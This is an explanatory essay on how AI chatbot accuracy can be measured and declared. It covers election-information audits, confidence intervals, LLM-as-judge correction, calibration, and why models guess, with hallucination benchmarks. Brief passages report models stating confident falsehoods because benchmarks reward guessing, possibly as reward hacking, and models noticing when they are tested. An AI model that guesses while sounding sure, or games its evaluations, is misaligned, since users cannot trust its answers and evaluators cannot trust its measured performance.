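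The October test also shows how much the choice of questions can change the result within one audit. Overall, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. The rate for those answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a sensible way to approximate real use, but people probably type longer and more personal questions into a chatbot than into a search box.

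An accuracy figure for one task also means little without a comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such results should be compared with existing search tools, which were never neutral or perfect either. The Oxford experiment had a control group for this reason. Without it, readers might have blamed the models for mistakes that people also make with a search engine.

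Declaring accuracy for each task gives users a figure they can apply, as long as the company describes the test questions and what it counted as an error. But a company that chooses the tasks can pick those its model does well. No list will cover every use of the product, so accuracy in the other uses would go undeclared.

### Leaving the figure to the company that builds the product

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the provider of the finished system responsible for declaring its accuracy. This largely defeats the argument when the product is narrow. The CV sorter has a purpose and a population, and the start-up can test it on applications like those its customers receive. A general-purpose model still has neither, but that no longer matters because nobody has to declare the model's accuracy.

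It helps much less with a general chatbot, where the company that made the model usually also provides the product and has not narrowed its purpose. A builder must also decide what to test, because the instructions and tools around the model can change its answers. The October voting test led to a dispute over this. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, the researchers did part of their work through an API, the interface through which other companies' programs use a model. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had internally compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable.

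An outsider cannot easily tell from an internal comparison who is right. The two sides may also be discussing different products. A voter who uses Claude's own website gets the model with Anthropic's default instructions, which the company said it had recently updated to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. A start-up that builds a voting assistant through the API gets the model without those instructions, though it can write its own. The "one answer in three" figure could therefore be a fair warning about the start-up's assistant but not about the website, and both would have to be tested to find out.

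Web search makes an even clearer difference. A model's training data end at some date, so it cannot know about candidates who announced later unless it looks them up. The same model could therefore be accurate about an election in a product with web search and out of date in one without it. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a test, using more than 600 prompts, of whether questions about the US midterms triggered a web search.

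A product's answers may also depend on what the company knows about the user, so States United Democracy Center included an account with a history of browsing pages sceptical of elections. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying such differences told the New York Times it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously. If the differences turn out to be large, a builder would need to test with several kinds of account, as a maker of facial recognition software tests with several kinds of face.

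### Sampling real conversations

Once a general-purpose chatbot is on sale, its population of cases is the conversations people have with it. The company that runs it can draw a sample of them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. About 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.

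That analysis measured what people ask but did not grade the answers. If experts graded a random sample of the answers, the result would come closer to accuracy in use than any benchmark. The questions would be in the users' own words, with the usual omissions, and the product would have its normal instructions and tools. The company would also not need to worry about contamination or the model noticing that it was being tested.

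Graders often would not know the right answer, though. They can look up a registration deadline, but if someone describes a rash in two sentences, nobody can tell from the conversation whether it was shingles. The conversation also does not record what the user did next, and in the Oxford experiment much of the accuracy was lost at that stage. Users may also reasonably object to having their private conversations read, and the law may restrict it.

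An average over all conversations would not be much use either. Suppose a chatbot is right on 97% of everyday questions and 80% of medical ones, so the relevant figure for a patient is 80%. If one question in ten is medical, its overall accuracy is 95.3%. If people start to trust it with their health and the share rises to three in ten, its overall accuracy drops to 91.9%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic expected the share of election questions to grow in this way as the vote approached.

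Only the company can do this kind of sampling, which gives it an advantage in arguments about outside audits. Bot Mutiny reports that when NPR pressed chatbots until most of them produced lists of candidates to vote for, OpenAI replied that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That may well be true, but only OpenAI has the conversations that would prove it.

Companies could test their products on samples of real questions and declare accuracy separately for each task. A provider could take 1,000 real questions about voting from a recent month, remove personal information, and have election officials write the correct answers. It would then put the questions to the finished product, with its usual tools, and let outsiders check the grading. The declaration would have to say that the result holds only for that product and that kind of question, and only until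 the next update or election. For questions about a rash, the company would need something closer to the Oxford experiment, with members of the public asking the questions and doctors who already know the diagnosis.

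## How precise a declared figure can be

Suppose a company tests its medication chatbot properly. It takes 500 real questions from customers, has pharmacists write the correct answers, and puts the questions to the finished product, which gets 450 right. The company can declare 90%, but another 500 questions would probably have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much such results typically vary. For a share p measured on n independent questions, the formula is:

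standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error here is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.6 points, in each direction, from 87.4% to 92.6%. The bank's range of expected defaults comes from the same formula, applied to a count instead of a share. The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows, so the company would need 2,000 questions to halve it.

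The interval describes the chatbot's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An interval for its accuracy on these 500 questions alone would be narrower. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its guide AI 800-3, shows that this choice can change a comparison, because two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

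### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the pharmacists wrote five questions on each of 100 drug leaflets. If the chatbot misreads a leaflet, it may get all five wrong, so the company learns less from them than from five questions about different drugs. The within-group correlation measures this. It is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated, and 1 if the chatbot always gets a whole group right or wrong together. For groups of m questions with a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by this factor:

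1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance triples. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of three, from 2.6 to about 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 85.4% to 94.6%. The 500 questions give the same precision as about 167 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated how grouping questions affects the standard error on real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The increase was to 1.10 times on a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, and to 1.88 times on a set of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. Outsiders therefore can't work out the margin of error from the number of questions alone, and Miller suggests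 publishing the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

Questions from real users can come in groups too. If 60 of the 500 questions are about the same painkiller, a model that has learned the wrong maximum dose could answer dozens of them incorrectly.

### Different answers to the same question

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that output still varies at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. The network, made up of nine countries and the EU, wrote the document for outside evaluators.

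The margin of 2.6 points already includes this kind of luck. The company can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions. A company that asks 500 questions five times and treats the results as 2,500 independent answers will therefore declare too narrow a margin.

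Two products with the same average can also fail in different ways. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two of the benchmarks, one with word problems about small tables and one with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, and their accuracy differed more between easy and hard problems. On the logic questions, they were more likely to be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A company could look for the table problems its product keeps getting wrong and warn users about them, but it can't do that for errors that vary between attempts.

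Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions, and agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. They want evaluators to publish this variation for each task alongside the average.

### New wording and new versions

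The margin doesn't cover differences in how people phrase a request. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request. If the company's testers tidied up the customers' questions, its 90% applies only to the tidied questions. It could test the original wording, or write several versions of each question and publish the lowest result as well as the average. If three wordings gave 91%, 90% and 83%, the eight-point spread would be wider than the whole interval from 87.4% to 92.6%.

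The margin also does not cover a model that has changed since the test. A start-up that uses a model through another company's servers may not notice a change, because the provider can adjust how it runs the model without renaming it. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One reason is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. The network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all settings, and to investigate if their results differ substantially from published ones.

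An announced upgrade is easier to deal with, but it may not improve the product in every respect. The Princeton researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability, which includes consistency and resistance to changes in a prompt's wording, had improved only marginally. A new model with a higher benchmark score may be less consistent than the old one, so the company needs to test the product again after an upgrade.

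### When another model marks the answers

Pharmacists can mark 500 answers, but many evaluators need to mark far more and use a language model as the judge. The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose it passes 95% of right answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of wrong ones (its specificity), and that it passes 90% of the chatbot's answers. The company can correct for the judge's mistakes:

true accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

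= (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 93.3%

Counting gives the same result. If 933 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge passes 887 of those and 13 of the 67 wrong ones, 900 in total.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which two statisticians published in 1978, to language models. They show that the direction of the bias depends on the product's true accuracy. With the judge in this example, the uncorrected figure is too low for any chatbot that is right more than 80% of the time, and too high for any that is right less often. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 65% of the time.

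The correction adds uncertainty because the company has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have marked. If it used 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an interval for the chatbot's accuracy of about 87% to 100%, more than twice as wide as the interval based on the pharmacists' marking. Even with unlimited test questions, the margin would still be more than five points, so having people mark more answers for checking the judge would help more than adding questions.

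*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. It scores judges by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. The judge in the example scores 0.75. On biology questions, a real judge scored 0.18 when marking one model's answers and 0.53 when marking another's. If an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model and uses them for both, the corrected figures can make the worse model look better, with apparent confidence.

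This could easily happen after an update. Suppose the new version of the chatbot is right only 90% of the time, down from 93.3%, but its wrong answers are so well written that the judge marks only half of them wrong. The judge passes 90.5% of all answers. Correcting this figure with the judge's old error rates gives 94%, and the company reports an improvement. To avoid this, it would have to check the judge against human marking again for each new version.

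### Errors that are too rare to count

If a test finds no errors, the standard error formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. After n independent cases without an error, a company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is because a product with error rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n cases, and that chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. A chatbot that answers all 500 test questions correctly could still be wrong about once in every 167 questions.

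Pieces advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. To show that an error rate is that low, a company would need to check about 300,000 cases and find no errors. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's chart, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. If the review found one error, the company would need about 474,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

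A company could avoid most of that work by having an automated judge read every summary and clinicians check only those it fails. A judge with the error rates in the earlier example would miss one in five bad summaries, so the company would need 375,000 cases instead of 300,000, but clinicians would read only about 19,000 of them. This method depends on knowing what share of errors the judge catches, which is hard to measure. The company would need dozens of examples of severe errors, and a product that makes them once in 100,000 cases produces very few. It could plant invented errors in good summaries, but those may be easier to detect than real ones.

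### An emergency-triage assistant

Sample size can be a problem even when errors are much more common than that. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to build an assistant that talks to callers on an emergency phone line and sorts their calls into urgent and not urgent. The assistant catches 97% of urgent calls, but the company doesn't know this yet. To declare a sensitivity of at least 95%, the company needs the lower end of its confidence interval to reach 95%.

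That leaves room for a margin of two points. Rearranging the standard error formula gives the number of urgent calls:

n = 1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 280

Only urgent calls count towards sensitivity. If one call in twenty is urgent, the company has to collect about 5,600 calls and find out which were urgent.

This is the minimum. With 280 urgent calls, the assistant can miss no more than eight, and one with a true sensitivity of 97% will miss eight or fewer only a little more than half the time. The simple formula also understates the number of calls needed for figures close to 100%. The Wilson formula, a more accurate version that gave the earlier ranges for the tumour program and the CV sorter, requires more.

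| What the company calculates | Urgent calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of 95% if the test result is exactly 97%, simple formula | 280 | 5,600 |
| The same, Wilson formula | 456 | 9,120 |
| Four-in-five chance that the lower end reaches 95%, Wilson formula | 814 | 16,280 |

These numbers are for callers in general. If the company wants to make the same statement separately for children, other adults and people over 65, it needs three times as many calls, and even more if urgent calls are rarer in one group. If only one in fifty calls about a child is urgent, it would take 14,000 calls about children to get 280 urgent ones.

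The company would also have to repeat the test after each material update. With three age groups and four updates a year, it would need about 67,000 to 195,000 calls a year. Someone would have to find out what happened to each caller. If that took ten minutes per call, the work would occupy about six people full time, even at the lower number of calls.

The company could cut this down by starting from hospital records, picking 280 patients who turned out to have emergencies and looking up their calls. It would then not have to follow up thousands of callers with minor complaints. But this would leave out people who needed an ambulance and never reached a hospital, and their calls may be the hardest to judge. Recorded calls also can't be replayed to an assistant that asks its own questions, because the callers were answering someone else's. Actors could play the patients, but the Oxford experiment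 on health chatbots suggests that results with stand-ins may not match those with real callers.

Reusing the same test cases after each update would also save money. It would make comparisons between versions more precise, because both versions would face the same easy and hard calls. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. But if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it does well on those 280 cases, the result will overstate how well it does on others. The International Network calls tuning a model on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. The company would need to keep some cases hidden from the developers and replace them from time to time.

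A sensitivity of 97% measured on 280 urgent calls is still useful. The company could declare "97% in our test, 95% at the lower end of the range", name the version, and say that the figure covers all ages together. A hospital trust could compare that with how often its human call handlers catch an emergency, if it has measured that as carefully.

### What evaluators publish and what they are advised to publish

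Miller wrote in 2024 that AI companies usually put the best benchmark score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller listed a few exceptions, including Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, but found that some of the report's intervals were probably too narrow because they ignored grouping. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark articles and also found that researchers rarely did statistical tests.

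Reporting has improved in places. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the Chinese model Kimi K3 and other models succeeded in exploiting software flaws. But Fiedler still described it as common in 2026 to report a judge's marks without correction or a confidence interval. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which tracks 101,843 results for 5,816 models, found systematic gaps in how people document evaluations.

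An interval can also leave out some sources of error. *PaperCritic* (2026) presents a small model trained to judge the soundness of scientific papers. On 100 test papers, the model had an F1 score of 45.1%, with an interval of 39.2% to 50.8%. Its lead of 5.8 points over one competitor had an interval from −0.8 to +12.6, so the two might be equally good. These intervals account for the choice of test papers but not for errors by the language model that marked the results. They also leave out differences between runs, because each model ran only once, so the true uncertainty is larger.

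NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark covers. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. The more technical AI 800-3, published in February, describes a type of statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Such a model can give narrower intervals from the same data, but it requires more assumptions.

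The International Network also asks evaluators to report uncertainty, run several trials per question and check automated judges against people. Some of its other advice makes intervals wider. To keep tuning separate from the final test, it suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 20% to 30% of a benchmark's questions for the final result. If a company uses 125 of its 500 questions, the margin on a score of 90% grows from 2.6 to 5.3 points. The network adds that an evaluator with a very large set of questions would not need to use so much of it for tuning. A company with only 500 has less room to do that, and would probably have to write more questions to get a narrower margin. The network does not say which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

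## Whether a model can state how sure it is of an answer

Even a precise accuracy figure does not help a patient decide whether to trust a particular answer from a medication chatbot. A confidence value beside each answer could help if the values are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. If the chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, it is overconfident at that level by 15 points. Chance does not easily explain a gap that large, since the confidence interval around 75 out of 100 runs from about 66% to 82%.

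### What a single calibration figure hides

A chatbot gives other answers with other confidence values, so testers usually average the gaps. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap in each band, and weight it by the band's share of all answers. The result is the expected calibration error. Here is an example with 500 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
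|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points too low |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 75% | none |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 99% | 200 | 188 | 94% | 5 points too high |

expected calibration error = (100 × 5 + 100 × 0 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 5) ÷ 500 = 6 points

A company could truthfully declare an average error of 6 points without revealing that answers given at 90% confidence are right much less often than that. The average also treats gaps in both directions alike, although a user loses little when answers at 60% turn out slightly more accurate than stated. The five-point gap in the top band is more serious, because at 99% a user would expect two wrong answers in 200 and gets 12.

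The chatbot can also be miscalibrated on particular topics within the 75% band. If 50 of the answers are about storing medicines, with 45 right, and 50 are about doses, with 30 right, the chatbot is 15 points too cautious about storage and 15 points too confident about doses. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tests ways of predicting whether an answer from a small open model is a hallucination. To check for this kind of error, it reports the calibration error for the worst topic as well as the average over topics.

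Confidence values can also be well calibrated without being useful. The chatbot in the table is right on 403 of the 500 questions, or 80.6%. If it displayed "80.6%" beside every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the number would not help users decide which answers to check. The Brier score reveals this problem. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The chatbot's actual confidence values score 0.149, while displaying 80.6% every time would score 0.156, so the actual values are slightly more useful despite being less well calibrated.

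### Where a confidence value can come from

A language model builds an answer from tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. Using this to judge whether the answer is true assumes that likely wording is likely to be true, which is often wrong. For example, a model asked how long opened eye drops keep may split its probability between "four weeks", "28 days" and "a month", so each looks doubtful although they mean nearly the same thing.

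Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem because the only possible answers are A, B, C and D. GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward the outputs they want, according to OpenAI charts reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Its calibration was worse afterwards, and customers get the later version. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives two reasons for such a decline. Rewards based on human ratings favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, and the later training often concentrates probability on fewer words. A provider may also not release the probabilities to a start-up that rents its model.

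Anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence in an answer as a number from 0 to 100 or a word such as "probably". This assumes that the stated confidence depends on how likely the answer is to be right, which ordinary training does little to ensure. In tests from 2023 and 2024, models stated similarly high confidence in right and wrong answers, though those models are now old.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Suppose the reward includes the Brier score as a penalty, and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is then 0.24 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.36 if it states 95%, so exaggerating lowers its reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a reward of this kind. A company can also correct the stated confidence after training, for example by changing every "90%" to "75%" if such answers were right 75% of the time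 in its tests. This makes stated confidence match average accuracy, but it does not help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it can fail when customers start asking about something new. Even accurate confidence figures help only if readers use them sensibly, which depends partly on wording.

A third method compares several answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, and the disagreement alone would have been a good reason to distrust them. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, turns this into a number. The company generates, say, ten answers to the eye-drop question. A language model then groups those that mean the same thing, so "28 days" and "four weeks" count as one answer. If seven answers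 are in that group, two give three months and one gives six weeks, the entropy is:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. In the *Nature* paper, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one roughly four times in five, and about seven times in ten when the researchers did not group answers by meaning. Entropy is not a probability, so the company still has to check how often past answers with an entropy near 0.80 were right.

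The method relies on a model giving a different answer each time when it has no sound basis for one. It therefore misses errors that the model repeats, such as a popular myth in its training data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. Generating ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one. Companies can combine methods, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents scorers that use the answers alone, the word probabilities, a second model as judge, or a mixture.

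Conformal prediction can start from any such score and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the emergency-line assistant sorts calls into five levels of urgency. The company takes 999 past calls whose correct level it knows and records the probability the assistant gave to the correct level on each call. It ranks the 999 probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 900th is 15%. For a new call, the assistant lists every level with a probability of at least 15%. The chance that this list includes the correct level is at least 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%.

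The guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor assistant produces longer lists, and a call handler who sees all five levels knows that the assistant has narrowed nothing down. But the guarantee requires that the new call could equally well have been one of the calibration calls. A heatwave can break this condition, and so can an update to the model, unless the company repeats the calibration with the new version. The 90% is also an average. If one call in ten is about a child, the assistant could list the correct level for 93% of adults and only 63% of children and still meet the guarantee.

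### Long answers and agents

All four methods are easiest to apply to a question with one short answer. A chatbot's reply about a new prescription may contain 20 separate claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That figure is of little use to a patient, because most of the claims are likely to be correct and it doesn't show which ones are not.

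A long reply therefore needs a confidence estimate for each claim. A second model can split the reply into claims, and the company can generate nine more replies and count how many support each claim. But the splitting can go wrong, and a true detail may not come up in the other replies. Multiplying word probabilities is worse, since the product shrinks with every extra word. Conformal prediction can work if the company has enough replies that experts have checked. It would set the support a claim needs so that, once claims with less are deleted, at most one in ten of the checked replies still contains a false claim. Patients would get shorter replies, which might omit a true warning that had too little support.

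It is harder for an agent to state how sure it is, because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose an agent reads an invoice for €1,500 as €15,000, finds the supplier's account and makes the payment. Its confidence in the last step can be high, and even justified, because €15,000 matches the amount it recorded. The company needs to know how likely the whole task is to go well. It can estimate this by running the task several times and checking whether the payments agree, but the runs have to take place in a copy of the accounting system so that the supplier isn't paid repeatedly.

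Conformal prediction does not apply directly to an agent's individual steps, because each step changes the situation at the next. The company can instead treat each finished task as one case. It then needs hundreds of completed tasks with known outcomes, and the guarantee covers only tasks of the same kind. That may be feasible for an agent that pays invoices, but much less so for a general assistant whose next task could be anything.

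### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why models produce confident false statements by looking at two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Later training should remove the false statements but does so only partly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also made this argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

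The proof for the first step compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any pretrained model can serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong statements. Half of the statements it has to judge are valid and half are random errors. The proof then shows that:

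share of false output ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, the share of its answers about birthdays that are false is at least 19.5% minus δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration in a weaker sense than the one used so far, because it only compares how much probability the model and the training text give to statements above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit. A pretrained model that never made errors would therefore have to be miscalibrated.

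A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how often a question will be about a fact the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The full bound subtracts δ, the 0.5%, and a third term, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the third term is 1.5 points and the bound is about 18%. With one million, it is 11.8 points and the bound falls below 8%.

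The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that the training text contains no errors. The last assumption is harmless, since errors in the text would only make the model's answers worse. The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more. Related drugs often interact with others in similar ways, so a model can get an interaction right without having seen it, and the theorem gives no figure for a medication chatbot. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala had a similar limit, because it treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a relaxed version, in which the likelihoods may differ from the average by up to a fixed factor.

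Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because no one could find the answer to some questions, but that models can abstain. Both sides can be right, since the small system avoids errors only by declining nearly every question, so the practical issue is how often a model should decline.

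The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores also train for guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit.

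### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 in one place, which does not fit its own formula.) The average score for an answer then depends on its chance of being right:

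| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. A tester could put the same questions to a model with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and compare how many it declines and how many it gets wrong at each. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An outsider could check it, because it requires neither access to the model's probabilities nor percentages in its answers.

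One objection is that the theory does not show how much of the guessing comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for answering instead of abstaining as causes, but do not separate them in an experiment. This matters for the remedy, because if a model cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, a penalty will make it decline both.

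Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. Kalai and colleagues want them in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can repair software. But Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, argues that a coding attempt is useful even if it may not work, whereas nobody should make up facts. The next test run usually reveals a failed repair, but a wrong drug dose may go unnoticed until the patient is ill. Ideally, the penalty would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does in each use, but Kalai and colleagues concede that this is impractical for a general benchmark. They also note that many benchmarks use a language model as grader, which may accept a well-written bluff.

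Some scoring now rewards models for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index in which accuracy on factual questions counts for 10% and not guessing counts for another 5%. Suppose a model has good grounds for 60% of its answers. If it declines the rest, it gets 6 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing, 11 in all. If it guesses the rest and gets a fifth of them right, it gets 6.8 for accuracy and nothing for not guessing.

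### How often leading models guess

The factual questions in that index come from a test that *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced to measure both recall and abstention. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate, as follows:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

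The guessing rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, a guessing rate of 59% applies to the other 40%, and 0.59 × 40% = 23.6% of all its answers are wrong. With a guessing rate of 4%, 1.6% would be wrong. The table applies the same invented accuracy to four leading models. The first rate is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the others are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October.

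| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 1.6 |

Carbon got 58% of the questions right and about 4.6% wrong, and Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. For Opus, the firm's net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 48 and the guessing rate was 50%, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A user mostly wants to know how often a definite answer is wrong. Leaving out partly right answers, that was about 21% for Opus, 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The questions are hard, because the test drops those that most models can answer, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower.

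The models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and Opus scores 48 to Argon's 46. With a three-point penalty, the same answers would give Argon about 42 and Opus about 13. This is a little unfair to Opus, which might have declined more questions if it had been warned of the higher penalty.

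The guessing rate also depends on the set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon in September, on the earlier version of the test, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the new version, a month later, the figures were 4% and 50%. A company could therefore have claimed about a third of its rival's guessing rate on the first version and about a twelfth on the second.

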